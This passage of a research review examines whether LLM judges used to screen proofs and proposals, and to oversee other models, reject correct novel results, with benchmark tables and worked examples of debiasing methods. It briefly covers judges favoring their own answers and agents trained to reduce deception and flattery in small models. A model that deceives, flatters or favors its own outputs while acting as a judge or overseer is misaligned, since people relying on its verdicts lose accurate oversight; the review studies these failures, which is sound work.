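| Fable 5 | 0.12 | 0.36 | 0.75 | 0.23 |
| Opus 5 | −0.22 | 0.39 | 0.83 | 0.07 |
| Opus 4.8 | −0.04 | 0.51 | 0.74 | 0.09 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | −0.01 | 0.36 | 0.56 | 0.07 |
| Kimi K3 | 0.03 | 0.40 | 0.70 | 0.18 |

In these pairs, the researchers tended to prefer the proposal that the judges rated as newer. The judges mostly ignored novelty and chose the proposal they thought more important, but their importance ratings had little to do with the researchers' choices. If the novelty ratings follow a bell curve, a rough calculation suggests that always choosing the proposal rated as newer would match the researchers' choices about 65% to 72% of the time, which is better than any model's actual verdicts.

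Most of these judges appear to ignore novelty rather than penalize it. They picked the better proposal roughly half the time, whether or not it was the more novel one, as we would expect if their choices were unrelated to novelty or quality. The exception is Opus 5, whose correlation of −0.22 suggests that it leaned toward the less novel proposal. That correlation is about two standard errors from zero, and one such result among five judges could be luck. The true uncertainty is also larger because many of the pairs share a proposal.

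The better proposals in this set tended to be newer, so an accurate judge would usually pick newer ones even if it didn't favor novelty itself. A judge that matched the labels 77% of the time, as the researchers did, should show a correlation of about 0.2 between novelty and its own preference. A correlation of zero would mean that such a judge was marking down some good proposals for being new.

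The most direct test would divide the 92 pairs by whether the researchers preferred the newer proposal, then compare the judges' accuracy in the two groups. But with so few pairs, only a gap of about 20 percentage points or more would be distinguishable from chance. The novelty ratings also come from the judges. If a judge mistook a new idea for an old one and marked it down as a result, this test would count the idea as familiar and miss the mistake.

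## Does the bias filter out correct new results in AI-assisted research and oversight?

AI systems can now write proofs and research proposals faster than experts can read them, so developers have begun to use LLM judges to decide which ones deserve a person's time. Judges also work in oversight, where one model checks another's work for mistakes or misconduct. If these judges favor familiar claims, they may discard correct new results that nobody then reads. That conclusion depends on five premises:

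1. Judges lean toward familiar claims.
2. The lean makes them reject correct new reasoning.
3. Adding judges doesn't remove it.
4. Selecting results or training models on the verdicts increases the loss.
5. No independent check recovers what the judges reject.

The best evidence that judges favor familiar claims is that they often reject answers that contradict what they learned in training. The evidence for the rest of the argument is weaker. Judges reject valid proofs, some of them often, but no study shows that they reject unusual proofs more than ordinary ones. Many judges are instead too lenient. Taking more votes from the same model helps only up to a point, and there is no direct evidence that training models on judges' verdicts causes more new results to be lost. Independent checks work well in some fields but don't exist in others.

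### Why judges reject valid proofs

Proofs are a good test because a proof should contain everything needed to check it, so rejecting a valid one is clearly a mistake.

In *AdvancedMathBench*, Kong, Wu and colleagues (2026) had eleven models judge 888 proofs that language models had written for university-level problems. Mathematicians had already checked each proof and marked its errors. The judges saw the problem and the proof but no reference answer. The table gives the results for six of the judges.

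| Judge | Accepts valid proofs | Rejects invalid proofs |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.5 (highest reasoning setting) | 78.9% | 73.3% |
| DeepSeek-V4-Pro | 78.1% | 70.6% |
| GPT-5.2 | 66.9% | 65.0% |
| Qwen3.5-397B | 91.5% | 55.2% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 94.0% | 49.0% |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 96.4% | 37.9% |

GPT-5.5 rejected about one valid proof in five. Kong and colleagues classified 95 of its false rejections by cause and attributed 94 to over-strictness. The judge had objected to a missing step that mathematicians conventionally leave out, an equivalent way of stating something, or a harmless choice of notation. In one example, a judge rejects a valid argument about stability because it uses a standard approximation without deriving it.

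Intern-S2, a much smaller model, rejected only 17 valid proofs. Twelve rejections were over-strict, and in the other five the judge didn't accept an equivalent convention. For example, a judge may reject a proof that builds the Borel sets, a standard family of sets, from closed intervals instead of open ones, even though both produce the same family.

At least the strictest judges rejected valid proofs more often on hard problems. On 31 problems at the level of doctoral exams, GPT-5.5 accepted 53.3% of the valid proofs, while Claude Opus 4.8 accepted 96.5%, so difficulty alone doesn't make a judge reject them.

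The scoring makes lenient judges look worse than they are. A proof counted as valid only if the experts found no errors, so a judge that overlooked a small notation error was marked wrong. GPT-5.5's false rejections are clearer mistakes, because the experts found no errors in those proofs.

In one case from *LemmaBench* (2026), GPT-5, acting as a judge, wrote that a proof's main argument was correct and that a faulty clause was never used later. It still rejected the whole proof because of that clause. Two other judges accepted the proof.

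### Research-level proofs

University problems have well-known solutions, so research problems are closer to the case of new results. In *Evaluating Research-Level Math Proofs via Strict Step-Level Verification*, Sun (2026) tested judges on 21 AI-written proofs from First Proof, a project in which mathematicians pose problems they have solved but not yet published. Experts had found 11 proofs valid and 10 invalid.

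Sun compared three simpler methods with an agent that expands each step of a proof in detail. The agent records which facts come from the proof and which from outside sources, then marks the step as verified, flawed or open. It rejects the proof if it confirms a flaw, but also if it makes no progress on the open steps in five consecutive attempts. The table gives averages over three runs. (Codex is OpenAI's coding agent.)

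| Method | Valid proofs rejected, of 11 | Invalid proofs accepted, of 10 |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.4, whole proof | 2.67 | 2.33 |
| Codex 5.4, whole proof | 3.67 | 2 |
| Codex 5.4, one sentence at a time | 2 | 1 |
| Codex 5.4, Sun's agent | 3 | 0 |

Every method rejected between 18% and 33% of the valid proofs. The agent's three false rejections came from conventions that the proofs didn't state. In one case, specialists assume that a certain kind of group is linear, meaning that matrices can represent its elements, but the general definition doesn't guarantee this. The agent accepted that proof when Sun gave it a reference solution and the problem's initial conditions. The other two rejected proofs were of the same result. For that result, specialists assume that certain matrix entries are positive, but the stated condition also allows zeros.

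With only 21 proofs, the differences between methods could easily be due to chance. Sun also found that Gemini 3.1 Pro classified all 21 correctly when told only to look for flaws or gaps, though its training data may have included discussions of the problems.

### Do unusual proofs fare worse?

Neither Kong and colleagues nor Sun sorted the proofs by how unusual they were, so their rejection rates don't show whether new reasoning is rejected more often. The reasons for the rejections provide some evidence, but it is mixed.

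An objection to a missing routine step has little to do with novelty. It could even affect ordinary proofs more, because authors skip steps they expect readers to know, while an author with a new argument has more reason to write everything out. Novelty also had little to do with two false rejections in *Not All Proofs Are Equal* (2026), where a verifier rejected valid proofs because they reused a line of reasoning without spelling out the analogy each time.

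The unstated conventions in Sun's study are better evidence for the worry. Small research fields have conventions that rarely appear in public text, so a judge is less likely to know them. This could put specialized work at a disadvantage whether or not its claims are new, especially when the judge is an agent that rejects whatever it can't confirm.

But unfamiliarity also led judges to accept bad proofs. According to Sun, the flawed proofs that fooled the simpler methods had a rigorous-looking format and presented false mathematics the model didn't know. If judges simply distrusted unfamiliar claims, they should have rejected these proofs first.

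Human experts can recognize a correct argument they didn't expect. In *First Proof Second Batch* (2026), by Abouzaid, Srivastava and colleagues, four AI systems attempted ten unpublished research problems, and at least two specialists graded each solution without knowing which system had written it. One system solved a problem about a randomly disturbed heat equation differently from the human solution, and the referees were impressed. They also found that AI solutions often gave routine steps in detail but glossed over the hardest ones, sometimes by appealing to "standard arguments". A judge that objects to missing steps in AI-written proofs will therefore often be right.

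### When judges accept too much

Leniency is at least as well documented as excessive strictness. *QEDBench* (Gonzalez, Amiri Bavandpour and colleagues, 2026) had 48 experts grade proofs by five models on 272 university-level problems, with instructions to give full credit to any complete proof, even one that took a different path from the reference solution. On a scale from 0 to 1, Claude Opus 4.5 scored the proofs an average of 0.18 higher than the experts did, and Llama 4 Maverick scored them 0.36 higher. Llama passed 90.2% of the proofs, and the experts passed 67.7%. Despite these averages, the judges may have marked down some valid proofs.

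A plausible explanation can make a judge accept a wrong answer that it would otherwise reject. In *A Plausible Explanation Is Enough to Mislead Multimodal Judges*, Cai, Wang and colleagues (2026) gave 14 judges questions about images, such as charts and medical scans, and changed only the explanation that came with each answer.

| Explanation | Wrong answers rejected | Correct answers rejected |
|---|---|---|
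| None | 42.4% | 23.3% |
| Plain justification | 29.7% | 12.6% |
| Step-by-step reasoning | 28.6% | 11.7% |
| Deliberately persuasive argument | 29.9% | 12.6% |

An ordinary justification misled the judges about as much as an argument designed to persuade. The judges accepted more wrong answers, but they also accepted more correct ones, so Cai and colleagues asked whether the explanations had improved their judgment or merely lowered their standards. They used two measures from signal detection theory:

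discrimination = z(share of wrong answers rejected) − z(share of correct answers rejected)

criterion = ½ × [z(share of wrong answers rejected) + z(share of correct answers rejected)]

Here z converts a share into a position on a bell curve, with 50% at zero. A lower criterion means the judge accepts answers more readily. With the averages in the table, a plain justification lowers the criterion from −0.46 to −0.84, while discrimination only rises from 0.54 to 0.61. Only the change in the criterion was clear across the judges, so the explanations mostly made them more lenient.

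An explanation led judges to accept more wrong answers only when it fit the answer. Generic text made them slightly stricter, and an explanation taken from another question made them much stricter. But two judges, Gemini 3.1 Pro and GPT-5.6 Luna, rejected more wrong answers when they saw a plausible explanation.

New claims usually come with an explanation, which may offset some of a judge's reluctance to accept them. This would help wrong claims as well as correct ones. Cai and colleagues didn't vary how familiar the answers were, so their study doesn't show whether explanation or unfamiliarity has the stronger effect.

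### What overall accuracy hides

Suppose, using invented numbers, that a judge screens 900 conventional results and 100 novel ones. It accepts 90% of the correct conventional results, 60% of the correct novel ones and 20% of all incorrect ones.

| Results | Total | Accepted | Rejected |
|---|---|---|---|
| Conventional, correct | 540 | 486 | 54 |
| Conventional, incorrect | 360 | 72 | 288 |
| Novel, correct | 20 | 12 | 8 |
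| Novel, incorrect | 80 | 16 | 64 |

The judge classifies 486 + 288 + 12 + 64 = 850 results correctly, an accuracy of 85.0%. If it accepted correct novel results at the same rate as correct conventional ones, it would accept 18 of the 20, and its accuracy would be 85.6%. The bias lowers accuracy by only 0.6 percentage points, but it raises the number of correct novel results rejected from 2 to 8.

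A judge with a worse bias can even score higher on accuracy. If the judge rejected every novel result, it would reject all 20 correct ones along with all 80 incorrect ones, and its accuracy would rise to 85.4%. *One-Sided Verification Under Limited Expert Review* (Nie, Ye and colleagues, 2026) makes the same point about hard research problems, where valid solutions are so rare that a judge can look accurate by rejecting everything. The paper proposes capping the share of valid solutions that a judge may reject, then comparing judges by how many invalid ones they catch.

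### Would more judges help?

A majority vote improves the result only if each judge is more likely than not to be right about the claim. If three independent judges each accept a correct novel result with probability 0.6, the probability that at least two accept it is

0.6³ + 3 × 0.6² × 0.4 = 0.648

The vote raises acceptance only from 60% to 64.8%. If each judge accepts the result with probability 0.4, the same formula gives 35.2%, so the vote rejects the result more often than a single judge would.

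In the example above, a vote of three would accept about one more of the 20 correct novel results. It would raise acceptance of correct conventional results more, from 90% to 97.2%. Overall accuracy would rise to about 93%, so someone looking only at accuracy would think the panel had solved the problem, even though the gap between the two groups would grow slightly, from 30 points to 32.4.

Real judges aren't independent, since even models from different companies make many of the same mistakes. If all three judges accept the same 12 novel results and reject the same 8, a vote still rejects those 8. *Theorist Toolbox* (2026), which describes a system for economic theory research, warns that a faulty step would go undetected if both the model that proposed it and the model that checked it treated it as correct.

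Repeated votes from one model have a similar limit. Nie and colleagues had the open model gpt-oss-120b judge each proof up to 64 times and rejected a proof when enough of the verdicts were negative. Extra votes helped at first, but the gains leveled off. More votes give a better estimate of how often the model would reject a proof, but they don't change that rate.

One of their results shows that a judge can consistently reject a valid solution. On a set of problems from the Putnam, a mathematics contest for undergraduates, no voting threshold allowed gpt-oss-120b to accept every valid solution and still reject any invalid one. It must have rejected at least one valid solution as consistently as any invalid one, so more votes would not have corrected the error. The valid solutions were the contest's official ones, which are not new, so the cause was probably something other than novelty.

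Asking the model to look for errors worked better than adding votes. Nie and colleagues first had the model search a proof for possible errors, both as a whole and in smaller parts, and then check separately whether each one was real and serious. On research-level proofs from First Proof, with false rejections capped at 5%, this method rejected 58.0% of the invalid proofs, while voting rejected 35.9%. The researchers chose the thresholds on the same proofs they used for the test, so both figures are probably too high for new proofs.

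They also used the method, with stronger models, on 11 OpenAI preprints and found real mistakes in all of them, but the main conclusions of all 11 held up after corrections. A judge that rejected every paper with a mistake would have thrown out 11 correct results. In another paper, the method found an error that 12 rounds of review by Claude Opus 5.5 and GPT-6 Astra Pro had missed.

### Does selection make the loss worse?

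Research results often go through several rounds of selection. If the judge in the example screened everything twice and its verdicts were independent, 81% of the correct conventional results would survive but only 36% of the correct novel ones. After a third round, about 73% and 22% would survive.

This calculation assumes that the second verdict is independent of the first. If the judge repeats its verdicts, a second round removes nothing more, and 60% of the correct novel results still survive. So although shared mistakes make extra judges less useful, they also mean that extra rounds of screening remove fewer additional correct results.

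Results from Kong and colleagues' own verifier suggest that a model often gives the same verdict when it checks a valid proof repeatedly. The verifier accepts a proof only if eight separate checks by the same model all approve it. On a small test set, a single check accepted 81.4% of the valid proofs, and the full verifier accepted 79.4%. If the eight checks had been independent, the verifier would have accepted only about 19%.

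Training on judges' verdicts could do more lasting harm, because a model that is rewarded for accepted answers will learn to write more answers like them. Reward models can also exaggerate slight preferences in their training data. But no experiment appears to have tested how this affects correct new claims.

Kong and colleagues' verifier offers some indirect evidence against such filtering, since it shows that training on a strict judge's approvals doesn't have to pass on the judge's strictness. Kong and colleagues first added expert-labeled proofs to the training data. Most of these were invalid, and training on them made the verifier too strict, so that it accepted only 56.8% of valid proofs. They then added about 1,200 repaired proofs that strong judges, including GPT-5.5, had approved. The verifier's acceptance of valid proofs rose to 81.4%, compared with 63.2% for GPT-5.5 itself. The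 test didn't show whether the verifier learned to accept unusual proofs as readily as ordinary ones.

### Checks that don't depend on familiarity

The harm is smaller if something other than a judge can show that a rejected result was correct. The best check is a proof assistant such as Lean, a program that verifies every step of a proof written in a formal language in the same way whether or not the claim is well known.

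In November 2026, Anthropic and then OpenAI released AI-written proofs that VP ≠ VNP, an algebraic counterpart of P ≠ NP that had been open since the late 1970s. Scott Aaronson's *I've been drinking wine in my kitchen* (2026) reports that both came with versions for Lean, a proof checker. Many claimed solutions to famous problems have been wrong, so a judge trained on text that called this problem open could reasonably have rated either proof as doubtful. But the Lean versions made such doubts about the reasoning irrelevant.

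*Beyond Correctness* (Porto, 2026) describes a similar case from July 2026. Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at Anthropic, used a language model to find a counterexample to the Jacobian conjecture, a claim about polynomials that had been open since 1939. A computer could verify the counterexample in seconds, and within hours formal versions existed in the proof assistants Lean and Isabelle.

A proof assistant accepts even fewer missing steps than GPT-5.5, but it applies fixed rules, so an author can fill each gap until the proof passes. Formalizing most research proofs takes a lot of work, and a proof that nobody has formalized yet may still be correct.

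Lean can confirm that a proof establishes a formal statement, but Porto points out that the statement may not be the theorem the author intended, so a human or AI still has to judge whether the two match. *OEIS Open* (2026), a collection of conjectures about number sequences for testing language models, acknowledges the risk of a mismatch and notes that wrongly formalized conjectures are probably easier to resolve. It also gives credit only for proving or disproving a conjecture, so a model that showed one to be as hard as a famous open problem would get none, although mathematicians might value that result highly.

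In experimental work, the outcome can play the role of the proof assistant. In August 2026, Chen, Wen and Kirchner, in *Automated Researchers Can Reliably Mitigate Alignment Failures*, reported on AI agents that searched for ways to reduce ten faults in small language models, such as deception and flattery of the user. The agents, based on Claude Opus 4.8, proposed a training method, tried it and received a score. For each benchmark, the score was

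share of the gap closed = (new score − original score) / (perfect score − original score)

A method that raised a model's score from 0.5 to 0.7 on a benchmark with a maximum of 1 closed 40% of the gap. The agents tried to raise the geometric mean of this fraction across several benchmarks, which is zero if any one benchmark shows no improvement. A strange method that worked would score well even if every reviewer would have dismissed it.

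The agents' best methods scored higher than the best ideas from 28 experienced researchers on all seven faults for which the researchers had proposed ideas. The comparison favored the agents because they could revise their methods after seeing results, while the researchers couldn't, and because the agents' best score was the highest of about 150 noisy measurements.

The experiments still relied on model judgment. Some benchmarks used LLM judges to grade answers. Each agent also ranked several candidate methods before choosing one to try, so a good idea that it ranked too low never got a score. This ranking may have narrowed the search. Of the methods for reducing flattery, 98% followed one approach from the existing literature.

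Chen and colleagues also used an LLM judge to encourage novelty. In two additional runs, an agent could try a method only if the judge rated it novel enough. The winning methods' novelty ratings rose from 39 to 64 in one run and from 42 to 66 in the other, and the new winners did at least as well on the benchmarks as the methods they replaced. In a separate behavioral test, one new winner did much better than the method it replaced and the other did worse. Judges can thus widen a search as well as narrow it, depending on what they are instructed to reward.

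Many claims, such as an argument about which safety problem matters most or a proposal for a year of research, can't be settled by a formal proof or a quick experiment. On research proposals, most of the models in *TASTE* did about as well as guessing. That leaves expert review, but experts can't correct the judge's rejections if the judge decides what they read. In the example of 1,000 results, an expert would have to reread all 414 rejected results to recover the 8 correct novel ones, or only the 72 rejected novel results if someone had already identified them.

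Different reviewers can also give a rejected result another chance, as *The Lancet* did for Marshall. If the journal had used the same judge as the society that turned him down, that judge would probably have raised the same objection.

### Should an overseer distrust surprising claims?

One reply to the worry is that an overseer should be skeptical of surprising claims because most of them are wrong. The example supports this. A judge without the bias would accept 18 correct and 16 incorrect novel results, so only 53% of the novel results it accepted would be correct, compared with 87% of the conventional ones. An overseer who wants to trust accepted results equally in both groups has to demand stronger evidence for the novel ones.

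But the biased judge rejects more of the correct novel results without rejecting any more of the incorrect ones, so the share of its accepted novel results that are correct falls to 43%. Skepticism toward novel results is useful only if it also keeps out more of the incorrect ones. Suppose a stricter judge accepted 60% of the correct novel results but only 5% of the incorrect ones. It would accept 12 correct and 4 incorrect results, so 75% of the novel results it accepted would be correct.

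The stricter judge rejects 6 more correct results and 12 more incorrect ones than the unbiased judge. This is worthwhile if rejecting a correct result is less than twice as bad as accepting an incorrect one. When an AI agent argues that a risky action is safe, a wrong acceptance could do serious damage, so a strict overseer makes sense. When a judge only chooses which proofs an expert will read, a wrong acceptance wastes some of the expert's time, and losing a rare discovery is probably worse.

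Nie and colleagues give a formula for the cost to the expert. If p is the share of results that are correct, then

results to read per correct one = 1 + (1 − p) × (share of incorrect results accepted) / (p × share of correct results accepted)

For the novel results in the example, p is 0.2. The expert would read about 1.9 results for each correct one with the unbiased judge and about 1.3 with the stricter judge. With the stricter judge, the expert would read 18 fewer results in total but miss 6 more correct new ones.

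People who run such a system may give too little weight to correct results that the judge rejects, because these rejections usually leave no sign that anything went wrong, while an incorrect result that gets through will often cause a visible problem later. If they adjust the judge only after visible failures, they will tend to make it stricter, even when it already rejects too much.

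## Which corrections have been tested?

Researchers have tested corrections for most of these biases, and many reduce the bias they target. The most promising correction for new claims is to use a strong reasoning model as the judge and give it a reference answer. Others adjust scores for length or fame, hide who wrote an answer, or combine several judges. But none of these studies tested its method on correct claims that were new to the judge. A correction that raises the score of every unfamiliar claim would help false claims as much as true ones.

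### Making a judge follow the reference

Judges often reject answers that contradict their training, and the easiest fix to try is a better prompt. Lee and colleagues tested four alternatives to their standard prompt, using GPT-4o and swapped reference answers: firmer instructions, graded examples, chain of thought (the judge writes out its reasoning before giving a verdict), and chain of thought repeated several times, with the most common verdict kept. The table gives the gap, in percentage points, between accuracy with the original references and accuracy with the swapped ones, averaged over the four datasets.

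| Prompt | Random swaps | Plausible swaps |
|---|---|---|
| Standard | 36.5 | 13.6 |
| Firmer instructions | 24.2 | 12.3 |
| Graded examples | 34.2 | 16.0 |
| Chain of thought | 39.3 | 7.6 |
| Repeated chain of thought | 41.1 | 5.7 |

Chain of thought nearly halved the gap for plausible swaps but slightly widened it for random ones. On SciQ's science questions, the random-swap gap grew from 48.7 to 66.2 points. Lee and colleagues conclude that when the conflict is large, chain of thought makes the judge rely more on what it learned in training.

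This is fairly good news for new claims, since most discoveries resemble plausible swaps more than random ones. The most surprising discoveries may be an exception. If the judge of 1982 found Marshall's claim absurd, asking it to reason first could have made it more likely to reject the claim. A prompt could also narrow the gap just by making the judge reject outdated answers more often, which would do little to help new answers get accepted.

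Training a model to reason seems to work better than asking for reasoning in the prompt. With reasoning, Qwen-3-30B's average gap fell from 29.9 points to 6.7 on random swaps and from 7.0 to 1.4 on plausible swaps. But Qwen-3-4B gained little, so reasoning isn't enough by itself. Lee and colleagues also suggest training judges on examples where the right verdict contradicts what the judge believes, but didn't test this.

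All of these methods need a reference answer, which a new claim usually lacks.

### Stricter scores for papers

A prompt can also change how a judge uses its scale. The open models that Akella and colleagues tested as peer reviewers scored most papers far higher than people did. The researchers therefore told two of the models what each score meant. A paper with fundamental flaws should get 1 to 3, solid work 6 or 7, and only work that shifts a paradigm 9 or 10. Most papers, even good ones, should get between 4 and 7. (The prompt wasn't quite consistent. It described an 8 as top 10% work but said that only 5% of papers should score 8 or higher.)

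The average error fell from 1.88 to 1.13 points for gpt-oss-120b and from 2.78 to 1.85 for Qwen3-Next, with the largest improvements on papers that people had rated low. But Akella and colleagues also raised the models' reasoning effort and allowed much longer outputs, so the new prompt may explain only part of the improvement.

A model's average error can also fall without the model getting better at telling good papers from bad ones. Suppose people give two papers a 4 and a 6, and a model gives both an 8. Its average error is 3 points. If a stricter prompt leads the model to give both papers a 5, the error falls to 1, although the model still can't tell the papers apart.

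For new work, how a model ranks papers matters more than the average score it gives them. Akella and colleagues didn't report whether the models still gave lower scores to disruptive papers under the new prompt. Reserving the top scores for paradigm shifts might help such papers, but it might also reward any paper that claims to be revolutionary.

### Showing a judge its own mistakes

Ohi and colleagues tried to reduce the preference for likely text by showing judges examples of it. They first looked for the clearest cases in their training data, using the formula

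example score = |scaled likelihood + scaled overrating|

Overrating is the judge's score minus the human score. Likelihood and overrating both run from −1 to 1, with an average of zero. An unlikely sentence that the judge underrated might have a likelihood of −0.7 and an overrating of −0.6, which gives an example score of 1.3. If the judge had overrated the same sentence by 0.6, the example score would be only 0.1. The researchers put the eight highest-scoring examples in the prompt, each with its human score. The original prompt also had eight examples, but they were chosen at random, so the prompts differed only in the choice of examples.

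| Judge and task | Bias before | Bias after | Correlation with people before | Correlation with people after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5, describing data | 0.38 | 0.32 | 0.48 | 0.58 |
| Llama2-13B, describing data | 0.17 | 0.02 | 0.40 | 0.46 |
| GPT-3.5, correcting grammar | 0.43 | 0.37 | 0.45 | 0.52 |
| Llama2-13B, correcting grammar | 0.21 | 0.18 | 0.48 | 0.52 |

The bias fell in all four cases, but the drops on the grammar task were small enough that chance could explain them. GPT-3.5 kept most of its bias on both tasks. More encouragingly, the judges' scores moved closer to human scores, which would not have happened if the examples had merely made the judges favor unlikely text.

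Both judges are old, and the test included no new claims. Adapting the method would require correct new claims that the judge had underrated, scored by people who knew they were correct. Historical cases such as Marshall's wouldn't work well, because their outcomes are already in current models' training data.

### Dividing out fame

PopDebias, the correction that Abdallah and colleagues proposed, assumes that a model's probability for an answer has two parts. One is a popularity prior, which is larger for famous answers, and the other is what the model would believe without it. Dividing by the prior should recover that belief:

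corrected probability ∝ model's probability / popularity prior

Suppose a model gives three answers the probabilities 0.5, 0.3 and 0.2, and their popularity priors are 0.6, 0.2 and 0.2. Dividing each probability by its prior gives about 0.83, 1.5 and 1. Rescaled to sum to 1, these become 0.25, 0.45 and 0.30, so the most popular answer falls from first place to last.

This correction goes too far if the prior exaggerates how much fame influenced the model. If the priors should have been 0.4, 0.3 and 0.3, the corrected probabilities would be about 0.43, 0.34 and 0.23, and the famous answer would still rank first. The correction also goes too far when famous answers really are right more often than obscure ones, because dividing out fame then discards useful evidence.

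The version that Abdallah and colleagues tested is gentler. It multiplies each answer's probability by

weight = 1 − b × (answer's popularity / highest popularity among the options)

and then rescales the results. If b is 0.5, the most popular answer has a weight of 0.5, and an answer a tenth as popular has a weight of 0.95. The method estimates b separately for each question, using features such as the model's confidence and the popularity of its choice. The researchers fitted this estimate on about 10% of the data, where the method could use the right answers. A final step moves all the probabilities closer together, which makes the model less confident but normally doesn't change its choice.

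PopDebias raised accuracy by an average of 27.6 percentage points across eight models on the popular trap, where every wrong answer is more popular than the right one. It raised accuracy by 2.2 points on the reverse version, where the right answer is the most popular. Adding a warning about popular answers or a request for step-by-step reasoning to the prompt raised accuracy by at most 4 points on trap questions from MuSiQue.

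The trap makes the method look better than it is, because always choosing the least popular answer would score 100%. Falcon-7B's accuracy rose from 26.5%, barely better than guessing, to 76.2%. With so low a starting score, the model probably didn't know that many answers, so much of the gain must have come from the popularity scores. The small gain in the reverse version suggests that PopDebias doesn't simply penalize popular answers. But popularity scores form a different pattern in each version, and the fitted estimate may distinguish the versions by that pattern.

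Abdallah and colleagues used PopDebias on models answering questions, not on judges. It requires a measure of fame and the model's probabilities, which many commercial services don't provide. Wikipedia page views can measure the fame of a name, but not of a whole claim. The right answers in the trap were little known but not new. The correction can't distinguish true new claims from false ones.

### Length, jargon and other surface features

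The best-known statistical correction estimates how a judge would have chosen if both answers had been the same length. Dubois, Galambosi and colleagues introduced it for comparing chatbots in *Length-Controlled AlpacaEval* (2024). In simplified form, they fitted

log odds that the judge prefers model A = difference in quality + φ × difference in length + adjustment for the question

and then set the difference in length to zero. If model A wins 60% of its comparisons, the log odds are about 0.41. If the length term accounts for all 0.41, A's corrected win rate is 50%.

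In a test of this correction, one version of GPT-4 was asked to write more briefly or at greater length. Its win rate ranged from 22.9% to 64.3% before the correction and from 41.9% to 51.6% afterward. The correlation with the Chatbot Arena ranking, which is based on people's votes, also rose from 0.94 to 0.98.

This makes comparisons between models fairer, but it adjusts a model's win rate over many questions rather than the verdict on a single answer. If a judge rejected a new claim because its explanation was too long, the claim would stay rejected.

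Reward models need a different kind of correction because developers use their scores for individual answers to train other models. Bharadwaj and colleagues added training pairs in which the rejected answer had a feature such as jargon or vagueness and the preferred answer didn't. This reduced average disagreement with people from 39.4% to 32.5% with little effect on a general benchmark. Too many such pairs could reverse a bias, as may have happened with length bias.

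Fein and colleagues proposed mechanistic reward shaping, which changes the internal workings of a trained reward model instead of retraining it. It needs few labeled examples, but it works better for simple features such as length than for complicated ones such as agreement with the user. Zhou, Huang and colleagues trained judges on answers with irrelevant features added, so that the judges would learn to ignore those features. This reduced the targeted biases, and the judges kept most of their general ability.

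These methods could help a new claim that comes with hedges, jargon or a long explanation, but they don't address a judge's doubts about the claim itself.

### Reducing self-preference

Chain of thought doesn't reliably reduce self-preference. Earlier work reported that it helps, but *Are LLM Evaluators Really Narcissists?* found inconsistent results after accounting for questions the judge couldn't answer. Self-preference fell for some judges but tended to rise for Qwen models and on the exam questions in MMLU. Yang and colleagues also found that chain of thought sometimes slightly increased self-preference.

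Another approach is to disguise the judge's own answer by rewording it. Mahbub and Feng (2025) found that replacing a few words with synonyms reduced self-preference, but the bias returned when they removed differences in style more thoroughly. Roytburg and colleagues repeated that setup with three judges on reading-comprehension questions. After they accounted for the judges' uncertainty, only Llama 4 Scout still favored its own wrong answers, by 6.5 percentage points. Qwen2.5-7B and Llama-3.1-8B chose their own wrong answers less often than other models' wrong answers. When a judge prefers a wrong answer because it doesn't know the right one, rewording can't help.

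Rewording could also help a new claim written in unusual prose. But the rewriting model may also judge the claim to be false, and could soften "causes" to "may contribute to" or drop a detail that looked like a mistake. Someone would have to check that the meaning was unchanged.

Yang and colleagues had more success when the judge compared each pair of answers separately on relevance, accuracy, depth, logic and clarity. The answer that won on at least three of the five criteria won overall. The idea is that a familiar style may influence a single overall verdict more easily than five specific ones.

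Self-preference fell by an average of 31.5% in the four judges tested, all of which had strongly favored their own answers. Most of that reduction came from LongCat-Flash-Chat, whose self-preference fell by 69.9%. The reduction for the other three judges averaged only about 10% to 19%, depending on how the researchers calculated the 31.5% average.

Part of the reduction may come from counting self-preference only when a judge chose its own answer in both orders. If the five questions made judges change their verdicts more often when the order changed, measured self-preference could fall even if the judges favored their own answers just as much. Yang and colleagues found that the judges still identified clearly better answers about as well as before, but they tested this on pairs with a large difference in quality, where order should matter least.

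When accuracy is one of five criteria with equal votes, an answer that makes a correct new claim can win on the other four even if the judge doubts the claim. It can also lose four votes to one to a polished but wrong answer, even if the judge recognizes that only the new answer is accurate. Giving accuracy more weight makes sense for someone who cares mainly about correctness, but it would also give the judge's existing beliefs more influence.

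### Bringing judges into agreement

Using several judges can cancel biases that differ from one judge to another. Zhang, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *UDA*, took this further by training a correction that makes individual judges agree more with the group. They started with Elo ratings, a system from chess that updates a player's rating after every game:

new rating = old rating + K × (result − expected result)

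The result is 1 for a win and 0 for a loss, and K controls how much one game changes a rating. With K at 32, a model that beats an equally rated opponent gains 32 × (1 − 0.5) = 16 points.

UDA uses a small neural network to adjust both K and the result for each comparison. The network takes in numerical representations of the two answers and of the judge's own answer to the same question. If the judge chose an answer much like its own, the network might reduce K to 10 and count the win as 0.7, so the winner would gain only 10 × (0.7 − 0.5) = 2 points. Training brings each judge's ratings closer to the average ratings from all the judges, so it needs no human labels.

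Zhang and colleagues trained UDA on 500 prompts, using ten models both to answer the prompts and to judge the answers. They then tested it on 100 new prompts whose answers people had also judged. In the table, spread is the standard deviation of the judges' ratings of the same model.

| Method | Average spread | Correlation with human ratings |
|---|---|---|
| Individual judges, uncorrected | 194 | 0.651 |
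| Individual judges with UDA | 71 | 0.812 |
| UDA without the judge's own answer | 66 | 0.510 |
| Average of all ten judges | not applicable | 0.89 |

UDA made individual judges more accurate and reduced extreme self-preference. Without it, judges rated themselves from 21% below to 56% above the other judges' average. With it, the range was 15% below to 4% above. But averaging the ten judges worked better than UDA, so UDA is mainly useful when running all ten each time is impractical. Accuracy was measured by correlations across ratings of only ten models, which don't show how often a judge was right about a particular answer.

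The judges agreed with each other most in the version without the judge's own answer, but their ratings matched people's worse than with no correction. Zhang and colleagues call this a "false consensus", and it is a reason to be cautious about using agreement as a goal. They also acknowledge that UDA may reinforce a bias that most judges share.

### When only one judge is right

Suppose ten judges score a correct new claim from 0 to 1, and a score of at least 0.5 counts as acceptance. Nine judges give it 0.2. One recognizes that it is correct and gives it 0.9. The average is 0.27.

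If a correction moves every score 80% of the way to the average, the nine low scores rise to 0.256 and the score of 0.9 falls to 0.396. One judge accepted the claim before the correction, and none accepts it afterward. The total error, measured from the correct score of 1, is 7.3 both before the correction (9 × 0.8 + 0.1) and after it (9 × 0.744 + 0.604).

This fits the theoretical argument for UDA, which uses the same kind of simplified shift toward the average and proves only that the total error can't increase, not that it must fall. The error falls when some judges score too high and others too low, because their errors partly cancel. When all the judges score too low, moving them closer together only spreads the error more evenly, and the best judge gets worse. Judges may often err in both directions on well-known claims, but they are more likely to all score too low on new ones, because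 they learned from much of the same text.

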